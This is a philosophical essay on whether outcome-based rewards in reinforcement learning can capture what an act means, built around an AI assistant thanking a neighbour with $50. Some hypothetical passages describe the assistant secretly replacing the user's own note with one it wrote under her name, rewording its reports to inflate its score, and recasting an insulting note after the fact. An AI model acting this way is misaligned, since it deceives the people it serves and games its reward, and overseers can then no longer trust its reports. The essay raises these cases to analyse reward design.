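# Can a reward for outcomes capture what an action means?

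## What it means for a reward to depend on outcomes, and for an action to have meaning

In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns numerical rewards to what happens, and software learns to act in ways that maximize the total reward. Many economists and moral philosophers similarly judge a person's act by the state of affairs it brings about. Yet people value some acts for what they express or how others understand them, and two acts that transfer the same money or objects can differ in meaning. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an objective defined over states of the world can capture this kind of value.

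Suppose a parent tells her AI assistant to thank the neighbour who minded her child for an afternoon. The assistant sends him $50 from her account, and can attach a note that makes the money a wage ("for your time") or a gift ("a small thank-you from both of us"). Either way, her balance falls from $1,000 to $950 and his rises from $200 to $250. The neighbour may be pleased by the gift but insulted by the wage, because it treats him as hired help when he thought he was doing a friend a favour. Another neighbour might not care, or might even prefer the wage. The example only requires that the two payments can differ in a way the balances do not show.

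### Four forms of reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through reward. The paper separates the question of what the task is from the question of which signal can express it. The parent is in roughly Alice's position. She knows she wants the neighbour to be properly thanked, and the open question is whether a reward can convey that to the assistant.

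The standard vocabulary is short. The *agent* is whatever chooses, here the assistant. A *state* is the situation at one moment, as far as the model of the task records it; for now, let it consist of the two balances. An *action* is one of the things the agent can do in a state, such as sending $50 with one note or the other. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions up to a given point. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over time:

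G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximize the expected return. Whether the reward can capture what an action means depends on what the reward is a function of, and there are four candidates.

| The reward depends on | Written | A value it might give |
|---|---|---|
| the state reached | R(s′) | R($950, $250) = 5 |
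| the state and the action | R(s, a) | R($1,000, $200; send as gift) = 5 |
| the whole history | R(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) | R(offered pay on Monday, …, sent as gift) = −1 |
| a verbal description of what the agent did | U(d) | U("thanked him with a present") = 5 |

If the reward depends only on the state reached, both notes earn 5, because both lead to the same balances. Whatever the assistant does afterwards, it starts from the same state, so the later rewards also match and the two returns are equal. Replacing 5 with another number changes both returns by the same amount. An agent that maximises return is therefore indifferent between thanking the neighbour and insulting him, whatever numbers are chosen.

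The example works only against a reward on states that record just the balances. If the state also records whether the neighbour is pleased, the two notes lead to different states, and R(s′) can be different for each. A reward on state and action can also differ between the notes if the list of actions has a separate entry for each. If the list contains only "transfer $50" and some other program writes the note, the reward is again the same for both.

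A reward on the whole history is useful when an action's meaning depends on earlier events. Suppose that on Monday the assistant, on the parent's instructions, offered the neighbour $50 for the afternoon. Sending the money with the note "for your time" now keeps that bargain, while sending it as a gift looks like forgetfulness, or like an attempt to pass off a debt as generosity. The offer didn't change the balances, so R(s, a) has to give "send as gift" the same number whether or not anyone made an offer. A reward on the history can give different numbers in the two cases, but it may have to cover a very large number of histories. With ten states and two actions, there are up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different histories of five steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on history in general are reasonable to learn from. They study *Markov rewards*, which depend on the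 current state and action (and sometimes the next state) but not on anything earlier, and they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward.

A reward on a verbal description, or *language-based utility*, draws the finest distinctions, since language already has the words "gift" and "wage". But U can then score the same act differently depending on how it is described, since "she paid him for the afternoon" and "she sent him $50 with a note" can both be true of it. Abel and colleagues mention natural language only in passing, as a way of stating tasks that reward may fail to convey because language and reward work at different levels of abstraction.

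### Two uses of "outcome-based"

In most of the philosophical argument, a reward is *outcome-based* when it depends only on the resulting state of the world and not on the act that led to it. Developers of language models use the phrase differently, for a training reward that depends only on the final product of a task, for instance on whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or a program passes its tests, and not on the steps in between. "End-result reward" is a clearer name for the developers' sense.

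A reward can be outcome-based without being an end-result reward, and the reverse is also possible. A reward for every minute that a room stays at 20 degrees is outcome-based, but it arrives throughout the task. A check on a finished thank-you note is an end-result reward, but it isn't outcome-based, because writing the note is the act in question and a grader who reads it can tell a wage from a gift. The check that fails the parent, "did $50 arrive?", is both. So an objection to outcome-based reward does not necessarily apply to end-result reward, and evidence that an end-result reward works well does not show that only states of the world matter.

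### Expressive meaning and social meaning

The neighbour's complaint about the wage could be about the parent's attitude toward him, or about what such a payment means where they live. The two are hard to separate because they usually go together.

*Expressive meaning* is the attitude that an act shows towards someone or something, such as gratitude or contempt. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, define expression as the way an action or statement manifests a state of mind. Expression differs from causation, since musicians can play sad music without feeling sad, and excitement sends some narcoleptics to sleep without sleep expressing excitement. It also differs from communication, which requires an intention that others recognise the attitude. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with the purse, though she doesn't want anyone to notice. Because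 expression is distinct from causation, we can accept that the note the assistant sends expresses gratitude, in this case the parent's, without settling whether software can feel grateful.

Their example of an *expressive harm* has the same structure as the $50 case. Some neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. On another day, a strong wind knocks over their bin and blows the bottles there. The litter is equally ugly and tedious to pick up both times, but the neighbours show disregard for you only when they toss the bottles.

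*Social meaning* is what an act counts as under a community's shared conventions. Haslanger, in *Social Meaning and Philosophical Method*, locates it in collective understandings and distinguishes it from the personal meaning an agent gives to her act. Objects can have social meaning too. An ear of corn may be food, a commodity or a religious symbol, and people handle it differently in each case. Haslanger builds on a definition by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who stresses that these meanings are contested and differ between communities, so an act often has several.

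In several of Lessig's cases, the physical act stays nearly the same while its meaning changes. In 1856 Preston Brooks beat Charles Sumner with a cane on the floor of the US Senate. Measured by injuries, this resembles a mugging. But as Lessig (1996) points out in *Social Meaning and Social Norms*, caning was how a master treated a slave, so the choice of weapon placed Sumner beneath his attacker, whereas a challenge to a duel would have treated him as at least an equal. A fine is closer to the $50, because the same sum can be a punishment or merely the price of doing something. Lessig reports a proposal by the law professor Dan Kahan to combine the fine with a short prison term or a shaming penalty, so that the fine clearly expresses condemnation. Similarly, sending a drawing from the child with the $50 would make it hard to mistake the money for a wage.

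In Lessig's account of taxes, the meaning of paying depends on what other people do. While everybody pays, paying is plain conformity, but once most people evade, the person who still pays becomes a "chump", even though that person's act and past conduct are the same. So even a reward that depends on the assistant's whole history will miss this sort of meaning unless the states in that history record something about local custom.

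An act can have either kind of meaning without the other. The shoplifter's glances show an attitude, though no convention makes a glance count as anything in particular. A visitor who doesn't know the local custom may fail to shake an offered hand, which counts as disrespect even though he has none. Anderson and Pildes, who give this example, would disagree with that description. They think expressive meaning is itself socially constructed, so the visitor does express disrespect, because public standards determine what an act expresses, not what is in the agent's head. They also deny that the recipient's feelings or even the prevailing opinion settles the matter. An interpretation has to make sense in light of the community's other practices and its history, and a community can be slow to recognise what its own habits mean.

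There is still a practical reason to keep attitude and convention apart. In *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, Jonker (2026) starts from a distinction made by the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke on the horizon *indicates* fire, because fire causes smoke. It may also *represent* a call to war, if people have adopted it as a signal. People can in principle agree to change what smoke represents, but not what it indicates. If the wage note offends only because of what it represents, people on the street could come to treat "for your time" as a friendly phrase, and it would no longer offend. If the note is a sign that the parent looks down on the neighbour, a new convention would not change her low opinion of him.

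### What belongs to an outcome

Whether the gift and the wage have the same outcome depends on what "outcome" covers. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, distinguishes two senses. The *narrow outcome* of an act is the sum of its downstream effects, leaving out the fact that the agent brought them about. The *broad outcome* is everything that would be true if the act were performed, including the act itself. In his example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing has the better narrow outcome, with one death instead of five. But its broad outcome also includes a killing, and someone who thinks pushing is wrong can try to attribute the badness to that killing.

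The neighbour's hurt feelings are an effect of the note. If feelings count, the narrow outcomes of gift and wage differ, and a designer could simply reward the assistant for pleasing him. In a harder version of the example, the payment app fails to deliver the note, so the neighbour sees only $50 and the parent's name, and nobody ever finds out what the assistant wrote. The narrow outcomes are then the same for all practical purposes. They are enough for someone who thinks nothing is left to regret, but anyone who thinks it was still a little wrong to treat a friend as hired help needs the broad outcome, or some source of value other than outcomes.

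A broad definition of outcomes, however, can include the act itself. A state that records "the parent paid him as hired help" contains the act, so a reward on that state is outcome-based only in form. If enough is written into the state, R(s′) and R(s, a) differ only in where the action is recorded.

Whether the two cases count as the same outcome therefore depends on how we describe outcomes. They are the same if we describe only the bank balances, but different if we include the relationship between the two households. A *canonical description* is an agreed way of describing outcomes that settles when two of them count as the same for purposes of value. Abel and colleagues rely on something like it when they write that Markov rewards can represent immediate worth "given an appropriate way to describe states of affairs". A related requirement, *extensionality*, is that a thing's value must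 not change when only its description changes. To apply this requirement to the $50, we must first decide whether "gift" and "wage" are two names for the same transfer, and so must have equal value, or names for different acts, whose values may differ.

### Four answers, and where they part

One answer is that nobody can rank outcomes, or base a reward on them, without first fixing a single description of them, including whether the gift and the wage count as the same outcome. Consequentializers, as Muñoz calls them, include an action's meaning in its outcome, so having treated a friend as hired help is one of the bad things that happened. Anderson and Pildes put meaning first. In their view, the parent owes the neighbour a certain attitude, and that attitude determines which consequences matter and what the parent may do to bring them about. *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay on AI alignment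 in The Gradient, places value in practices such as friendship or mathematics, where acting well means promoting friendship in a friendly way or kindness kindly.

These answers differ on whether any reward function can distinguish a gift from a wage, and on how much its designer must include in the states for it to do so. They also differ on how to interpret evidence about people. People may respond differently to the same payoff when it is described differently, either because they are confused or because they learn from the description what they are doing. Finally, the answers imply different advice for developers about training. A trained agent will pursue whatever the reward actually measures, whether or not that is what the parent meant by thanking him.

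## The view that good outcomes need one fixed description

Before the parent's assistant can compare the gift with the wage, someone has to decide what its record of the world contains and when two entries in that record describe the same outcome. People who hold this view want to settle both questions first and keep the answers fixed while they assign values. They can accept almost any list of things worth recording, as long as it doesn't change whenever a choice looks odd or someone describes that choice in new words.

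Formal decision theory does not supply a fixed list of the relevant aspects of an outcome. In the standard framework, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function that gives the outcome of performing it in each possible state of the world. Savage required a description to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed", but what is relevant depends on what the agent cares about. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) finds that every textbook problem relies on the assumption that its description includes everything the agent cares about. When a textbook lists bets on the colour of a ball and gives the payoffs in money, it assumes that the gambler takes no pleasure in the colours.

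The agent may also have in mind different states and outcomes from those the theorist wrote down. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based decisions*, therefore start from sentences. In their model an action has the form do(φ), meaning "make φ true". The sentence φ leaves most things open, so the agent fills in the rest by picking, from the states where φ holds, the one she considers closest to the present state. Two people considering do(minimum wage = $15) agree about the wage but may expect different numbers of businesses to close. For the assistant, do("the neighbour is thanked") is just as open, and the closest state might include a wage note. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if someone's preferences among such actions satisfy certain axioms, a theorist can construct the states, probabilities, utilities and measure of closeness from those preferences. The model also allows an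 agent to value two logically equivalent sentences differently, which defenders of a fixed description regard as a defect.

### Maurice's holiday

John Broome gave the main argument for restricting descriptions in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He argues against a view, going back to David Hume, that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. A moderate Humean thinks consistency still rules out many combinations, while an extreme Humean allows any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists two basic conditions on preferences. *Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other. *Transitivity* requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

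Broome's traveller, Maurice, seems to violate transitivity. He would rather stay home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay home:

home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Maurice has an explanation. Staying home when he could have gone to the mountains would make him look like a coward, whereas nobody thinks it cowardly to skip Rome. He therefore sees four outcomes where we saw three, and he ranks them without a cycle:

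home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountains refused)

This is a reasonable explanation, but Maurice could have split the outcomes without one. Suppose we always add to an outcome the alternative that he turned down. His three choices then involve six outcomes:

- home, not Rome > Rome, not home
- Rome, not mountains > mountains, not Rome
- mountains, not home > home, not mountains

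Transitivity only constrains comparisons that share an outcome, and no outcome appears on more than one line, so these preferences can't violate it. No three numbers satisfy r(home) > r(Rome) > r(mountaineering) > r(home), but with six outcomes a reward function can fit the preferences by giving 1 to everything on the left and 0 to everything on the right. In the same way, an assistant that chose the gift over the wage, the wage over no payment, and no payment over the gift, all for no reason, would count as a consistent maximiser.

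Mamou calls this the emptiness problem. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) describe redescription as a strategy theorists use to protect an axiom from counterexamples, such as those of the economist Amartya Sen. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović also discusses Broome's warning that this strategy can make the requirements of rationality empty.

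Broome offers two solutions. Under his *principle of individuation*, two outcomes are distinct exactly when they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. If looking like a coward is no reason to prefer one way of staying home to another, then Maurice has only three outcomes and his preferences are irrational. Under the alternative, a *requirement of indifference*, Maurice may split outcomes as finely as he likes, but he must value two of them equally unless their difference makes it rational not to. The philosopher Schwarz, responding to Baccelli and Mongin, leans towards a similar approach that would keep the usual rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function. A designer who took this approach could include the typeface of the thank-you note in the assistant's record, provided that every typeface earned the same reward.

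Both remedies require us to call some preferences irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot do. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

James Dreier, whose 1996 reply Mamou discusses, tried to save the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about. Maurice's four-outcome ranking implies that he prefers home (Rome refused) to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home means refusing it. But he can imagine it, and Dreier counts him as rational if he does have the preference and irrational if he just hadn't noticed the cycle.

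Mamou answers with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices, but because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed home. Nothing in her story suggests that she prefers any version of staying home to skiing in the mountains, so she fails Dreier's test even though her choices seem sensible. Dreier could test every relation between every pair of options, but Mauricette would then have to consult a great many imaginary preferences to choose a holiday.

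Mamou proposes using one theory to determine which descriptions capture what an agent cares about, then using decision theory to check the agent's consistency under the chosen description. Maurice may list three outcomes or four, but he cannot claim that both lists include everything relevant to him. This may well rescue the moderate Humean's position, but it is less help to someone designing a reward. She needs the right description before she can start, and Mamou is proposing that philosophers develop the theory that would identify it.

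### The same outcome in other words

The second argument for a fixed description is extensionality, the principle that new wording alone should not change a thing's value. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Under programme A, "200 people will be saved". Programme B gives a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. Most people prefer A to B. Under programme C, "400 people will die". Programme D gives a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people prefer D to C. If only the number of deaths and their probabilities matter, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so Tversky and Kahneman treated the reversal as an error.

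An artificial agent with this habit would be easy to manipulate. If it scored "200 saved" at 5 and "400 dead" at −5, whoever worded its reports would control its choices. If it worded its own reports, it could raise its score without doing anything better.

Extensionality does not force us to use a single level of detail, however. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the objects of belief and desire are all propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the more specific ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For the $50, if the assistant always attaches one of the two notes,

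Des(sent) = Des(sent as gift) × P(gift | sent) + Des(sent as wage) × P(wage | sent)

If the gift is worth 5, the wage is worth −3, and the assistant chooses the gift three times out of four, then "sent $50" is worth 5 × ¾ − 3 × ¼ = 3. The parent can use the coarse description or the finer ones as long as their values agree, so she cannot value "sent $50" at 6. But Mamou points out that Jeffrey's formula does not settle whether Maurice is rational, since Maurice can still insist that plain "staying home" never described the choice he faced.

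A fixed description also lets someone other than the agent find mistakes. If Maurice may revise his outcomes after he has chosen, Mamou notes, he or an observer can always blame the description and excuse the reasoning. The parent has the same problem if her assistant decides afterwards that the wage note was "a frank acknowledgement of his time". She can hold the assistant to an agreed record by looking up the balances and asking the neighbour whether he was pleased. This is a good reason to agree on the entries beforehand, but a poor reason to keep them few, because the balances are the easiest entry to verify and are the same for the gift and the wage.

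### Meaning as a cause of hurt and trust

A defender of this view can take meaning into account by recording its effects. The note pleases or hurts the neighbour, changes how much he trusts the parent, and affects whether he expects money the next time he helps. A designer might give 2 points if the neighbour is pleased and −4 if he is hurt, plus 6 if he remains willing to mind the child. Suppose the gift pleases him and he remains willing, for a total of 8. The wage hurts him and leaves an even chance that he remains willing, so its expected total is −4 + 3 = −1. The numbers are invented, but with rewards like these the assistant can learn to prefer the gift without any theory of what gifts mean.

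The same scoring would favour the wage for a neighbour who found gifts of money embarrassing, and it would follow local custom wherever custom shapes what people feel. The designer doesn't have to settle what the note expresses. Anderson and Pildes, who deny that the recipient's feelings determine what an act expresses, would object that this leaves out what matters. A contemptuous note wouldn't lower the assistant's score if a thick-skinned neighbour laughed it off, while a kind note would count against the assistant if an irritable neighbour took offence.

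An effect to record is harder to find when nobody discovers the slight. Suppose the parent writes a few lines of thanks herself and asks the assistant to send them with the $50. The assistant discards them and sends its own note under her name. The neighbour believes that his friend wrote it, and the parent believes that he read her words. Neither learns otherwise, and her own note would have pleased him just as much. Every effect in the designer's record is the same for both notes, so they earn the same reward, even though the neighbour has a message his friend did not write and never received her thanks.

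One could accept this verdict. Such substitutions tend to be discovered, and people who discover them feel foolish or betrayed. Our unease about the undiscovered case may be a habit we formed in cases with victims and carry over to one where nobody is worse off. But anyone who accepts the verdict has to say the same about a friend who mocks you behind your back and is never caught, and many people would find that hard to do.

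Another reply is to value a reliable disposition to leave people's words alone. An assistant that replaces them whenever it expects to get away with it will sometimes be caught. If the neighbour discovers one substitution in fifty, and each discovery does 100 points of damage to the friendship, the average damage is 2 points per substitution. That is a practical reason to want an assistant without this habit, but it locates the badness in other notes. If we stipulate that the assistant makes this one substitution and never another, the reply gives no reason to call it bad. The designer also can't reward reliability using a record of each note's effects alone, because some entry must show what the assistant did when nobody was looking.

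Philosophers can disagree about how much detail an outcome needs. Wedgwood (2009), in *Intrinsic Values and Reasons for Action*, considers the state of affairs in which Chris lives to 85. It isn't good if Chris spends his whole life in excruciating pain and dementia, so we cannot assign it an intrinsic value until we know more. Borrowing a term from Michael Zimmerman, Wedgwood calls such a state "evaluatively inadequate". If it matters who wrote the note, "a warm note reached the neighbour" is inadequate in the same way. Someone who accepts the first reply will say that the description was already complete.

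### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects extensionality. In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) he argues that a reasonable person can value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing both are true of it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical* because they would form a cycle if we replaced the two descriptions with a single outcome. He thinks they can be rational because each description draws attention to a real reason.

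The parent could be in a milder version of this position. She would rather repay the neighbour than leave his favour unanswered, but she would rather leave it unanswered than treat a friend as hired help. She knows that sending $50 "for your time" would both repay him and treat him as hired help.

The difficulty for Bermúdez is that Agamemnon knows the obedience and the murder are one act, so it is hard to see why he should keep a separate preference for each description. His preferences may also hold only when other things are equal. On those terms, he would rather obey than fail the fleet, and would rather fail the fleet than kill his child. These two preferences do not make a cycle, because other things are not equal at Aulis. A designer could record both "obeyed the goddess" and "killed his daughter" and give the whole outcome one value. The record would be fixed, though she would still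 have to decide how much each fact weighs.

Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, give Bermúdez some support. They argue that requiring the same preference under every description assumes that rational preferences are complete, which they doubt. If Agamemnon has no settled ranking of loyalty against love, a new description can't contradict it. This seems the most promising defence of rational framing, but it covers only people who have not made up their minds. It also gives a designer little guidance, because a reward function assigns a number to every outcome and so ranks all of them.

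Other critics question whether the descriptions in the usual experiments are equivalent. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues that experimenters sometimes wrongly assume they are, and that the results then show nothing about anyone's rationality. For instance, "200 people will be saved" does not state what happens to the other 400. Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) think Bermúdez neglects the social setting, in which a listener can reasonably infer something from a speaker's choice of words. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that framing effects may be rational in more cases than Bermúdez allows, including many of the "canonical experiments".

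Neither Mandel's objection nor Thibodeau and Holmes's refutes extensionality, but both narrow what it can rule out. Under extensionality, the assistant must value "his balance rose by $50" and "$50 was added to his balance" equally, but it may value "paid him for the afternoon" differently because that phrase gives new information about what the parent did.

### Whether an insult justifies a preference

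Broome's principle of individuation seems to allow the same information. If the neighbour has reason to prefer a present to a note that treats him as hired help, then the gift and the wage are different outcomes, whatever the balances are. The principle doesn't limit such reasons to things he will experience. If he has reason to want thanks that his friend really wrote, not just to believe he has them, then the undiscovered substitution is a different outcome too. Even Maurice's case depends on meaning, since the two ways of staying home differ only in whether he looks like a coward.

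So a fixed description does not have to be thin. The principle would still constrain the assistant. Once the parent grants that a wage note insults this neighbour, the assistant can't treat the two outcomes as the same when the wage would be more convenient. It also can't excuse an inconsistent choice by treating outcomes as different because of typeface.

But the principle cannot settle how to describe outcomes before values are settled, because the designer must already know which differences make a preference rational. If one designer thinks paying a friend a wage is insulting and another thinks only a snob would mind, they will list different outcomes, and both will have applied Broome's principle correctly. Broome can accept this because he believes that reason judges preferences as well as their consistency. But a designer who hoped to avoid that judgment by listing outcomes must decide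 whether the insult is a reason to prefer one outcome to another before she can include it in a description.

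## The view that meaning can be written into the outcome

Suppose the designer has decided that a wage note insults the neighbour and that the assistant shouldn't send one, even if he never finds out. She can still give the assistant a ranking of outcomes if she counts the insult as part of the outcome. *Consequentializing* means restating a theory about right acts as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts.

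Philosophers have been revising their accounts of what makes an outcome good or bad since the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. When critics called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for swine, John Stuart Mill replied that intellectual pleasures rank above bodily ones. G. E. Moore counted things other than pleasure as good, and by 1948 A. C. Ewing counted a broken promise as bad in itself.

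### Turning a rule into a ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a recipe from James Dreier, the philosopher who came to the moderate Humean's defence over Maurice. Dreier takes the features of an action that a theory considers relevant and builds them into the consequences. For the parent's rule against treating a friend as hired help, the recipe goes like this:

1. Find the feature that makes the act wrong. Sending the $50 with the note "for your time" treats a friend as hired help.
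2. Count that feature as a fact about the broad outcome, which includes the act. The outcome now contains the two balances and the fact that the parent treated her friend as hired help.
3. Rank every outcome that contains this fact below every available outcome that doesn't.
4. Have the agent bring about the highest-ranked outcome it can.

The assistant then sends the gift, as the original rule required. Step 3 makes the rule absolute. If the parent wants a rule that other benefits can outweigh, she can use a penalty, for example 5 points for getting the money to the neighbour and −8 for the insult. The gift then earns 5 points and the wage −3, but the assistant will send the wage note whenever it brings more than 8 points of other benefits. If the other benefits can never exceed 10 points, a penalty of 11 makes the rule absolute again, at least for a single choice. If they have no limit,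 no finite penalty is large enough, and the designer has to compare outcomes by insult first and use everything else only to break ties.

This method handles the cases that a record of effects could not. When the payment app fails to deliver the note, the gift and the wage have the same effects, but only one of the broad outcomes includes an insult. When the assistant replaces the parent's message with its own and nobody notices, the designer can add "discarded her words" to the outcome and subtract points for it.

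### Abe, Bert and Carl

So far the designer has needed only one ranking of outcomes, the same for everyone, but that isn't enough for many ordinary rules. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. If each broken promise subtracts one point, the outcome is worth −1 if Abe breaks his promise and −2 if he keeps it. A larger penalty doesn't help, since at 100 points per broken promise the outcomes are worth −100 and −200, and breaking the promise still scores higher.

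Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, calls a rule of this kind an agent-centred restriction. It prohibits an act even when the act would prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. The parent might hold such a rule about wage notes. Perhaps two other families on the street are about to send such notes to their own friends, but would be too embarrassed to do so if they saw how badly hers was received. Under the rule, she still shouldn't insult her neighbour to deter them.

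One might try to save the shared ranking by making Abe's breach worse than the other two put together. But Bert could face the same choice, with Abe and Carl about to break their promises, and he should keep his promise too. Write A for the outcome in which only Abe breaks his promise, AC for the one in which Abe and Carl both do, and so on. If fewer breaches are better, other things being equal, then A > AC and B > BC. Bert's restriction requires AC > B, and Abe's requires BC > A. Together these give

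A > AC > B > BC > A

so A would have to be better than itself. Nathan Robert Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, sets out a contradiction of this form with three would-be killers called Hans, Franz and Jens.

The usual solution is an *agent-relative ranking*, which may order the same outcomes differently depending on whose act we are judging. Abe's could be

r(Abe) = −3 × (promises Abe breaks) − 1 × (promises others break)

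Breaking his promise now scores −3 for Abe and keeping it scores −2, so he keeps it. Bert's ranking has the same form but gives more weight to Bert's promises. The usual rationale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Abe has a responsibility for his own promises that he doesn't have for anyone else's. People's rankings differ in other parts of life too. In Dreier's example, I may prefer my children's safety to your children's while you prefer the reverse, and neither of us is mistaken.

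The weight of 3 fails if Abe could prevent four breaches by committing one, and forbidding a breach that prevents fifty would require a weight above 50. Making the ranking relative to Abe also doesn't cover trades between his own promises. If breaking one today would prevent him from breaking two tomorrow, breaking it today ranks higher, at −3 against −6. Muñoz describes a trolley case with this structure, in which you started the trolley yourself and can reduce your own murders from five to one by pushing the large man. The ranking has to be relative to the time as well as the person to forbid the push.

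A designer can easily make a reward relative to the agent, because in a reward on states and actions, R(s, a), the action is always the agent's own. If three households install assistants with the same penalty of 8 for "send as wage", each assistant will avoid sending its own wage note even when sending it would stop the other two from sending theirs, as long as the states don't also count the others' notes. Relativity to time is harder, because the return adds up everything the agent does later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wage note today incurs a penalty of 8, while one tomorrow and another the day after incur a total of 8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 13.7. The assistant would insult the neighbour today to avoid insulting him twice later.

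To keep a shared ranking, Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty suggest that everyone should give priority to minimising the number of promises that are broken *in order to prevent* other broken promises. Abe's breach would then be of a particularly bad kind, and Bert's and Carl's would be ordinary. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, finds this deeply implausible.

Nathan Robert Howard proposes describing outcomes from the agent's point of view. In his example, Lois Lane has enough battery for one call to save the world, and she can ring either Clark Kent or Superman. The same man will come whichever number she dials, but she doesn't know that, so she should ring Superman. The outcomes that matter to her choice depend on how she thinks of the people in them. In the same way, "I myself kill" is an outcome that only Franz can have in mind when he thinks about his own killing. Hans and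 Jens never face that outcome, so everyone can rank "I myself kill" below "two others kill" without contradiction. This proposal gives up extensionality, since the same killing has a different value when the killer thinks of it as his own. People who want a fixed description will reject that, although the designer who writes R(s, a) has done something similar.

### The second-largest slice

In one of Amartya Sen's counterexamples to the usual axioms, a guest likes cake but thinks it greedy to take the largest slice. He takes the small slice when the host offers only a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. His preferences show *menu dependence*, which means that his ranking of two options changes with what else he could have chosen.

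No ranking of slices fits both choices, because the first requires ranking small above medium and the second requires the reverse. Giving the two slices the same value would permit both choices, but it wouldn't explain why he reliably leaves the medium slice on one tray and takes it from the other.

A ranking of slices together with menus does fit. Let the slices be worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and subtract 5 for taking the largest on offer:

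| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slices on the tray | 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 | not offered |
| Three slices on the tray | 1 | 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The guest maximises this score on both occasions. Sen calls the slice the guest ends up with the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also covers how he got it, including who chose it and what else was on the tray. The guest can enjoy the largest slice without having been greedy if the host serves it to him, although the culmination outcome is the same as if he had grabbed it.

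What the $50 means can depend on a menu too. Suppose the payment app requires a label and offers only "payment for services". The neighbour would have little reason to mind, since the parent had no other label to choose. But if the app then adds a "gift" label and she still chooses "services", she has turned down the friendlier description. A designer who wants the assistant to account for this must record the labels it could have used as well as the one it picked.

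Including the available options in the description of an outcome raises the same problem as Maurice's case, where he could excuse any cycle of preferences by adding the rejected alternative to each outcome. Broome's rule is that outcomes differ only where the difference justifies a preference. Under this rule, the guest could count the other slices on the tray as part of the outcome, because avoiding greed is a reason to leave a slice alone. He could not rank slices differently on Tuesdays, because the day of the week gives him no reason to. The method of writing meaning into outcomes doesn't include such a limit, so anyone using it has to add one.

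### Three reasons for restating a theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts philosophers who consequentialize into three types, according to their purpose. *Earnest* consequentializers, such as Portmore, are attracted by the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. But they dislike what utilitarians infer from it, for instance that we may kill an innocent person whenever this produces slightly more happiness. They hope to keep the idea and avoid such conclusions by ranking outcomes in a more sophisticated way.

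*Notational* consequentializers, such as Dreier, think the restated theory and the original are the same theory in different words, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If one philosopher calls equality a good feature of an outcome and another calls it something that helps make an act right, Dreier thinks they will soon find that they don't disagree. On his view, calling an outcome best means little more than calling it the one to choose.

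Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that these two projects undermine each other. If the restated theory is the original in different words, it can't be more attractive than the original. And if "best" just means "most worthy of choice", then the idea that we may always choose the best is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Schroeder also doubts that "best" means this. A deontologist can hold that happiness makes outcomes good and that people's rights limit how we may pursue it. The two differ because happiness comes in degrees and can be traded off, while under a right an act is either permitted or forbidden.

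*Pragmatic* consequentializers restate a theory so they can use tools that work on rankings, without making any claim about what morality is really like. Seth Lazar, for example, does this to apply decision theory to a non-consequentialist theory when the agent is unsure of the facts. This reason also suits a designer of rewards. She wants the assistant to send the gift, and the right numbers can achieve that whether or not they reflect why the wage is wrong. But Schroeder lists several drawbacks of pragmatic restatement, and most of them would apply to her.

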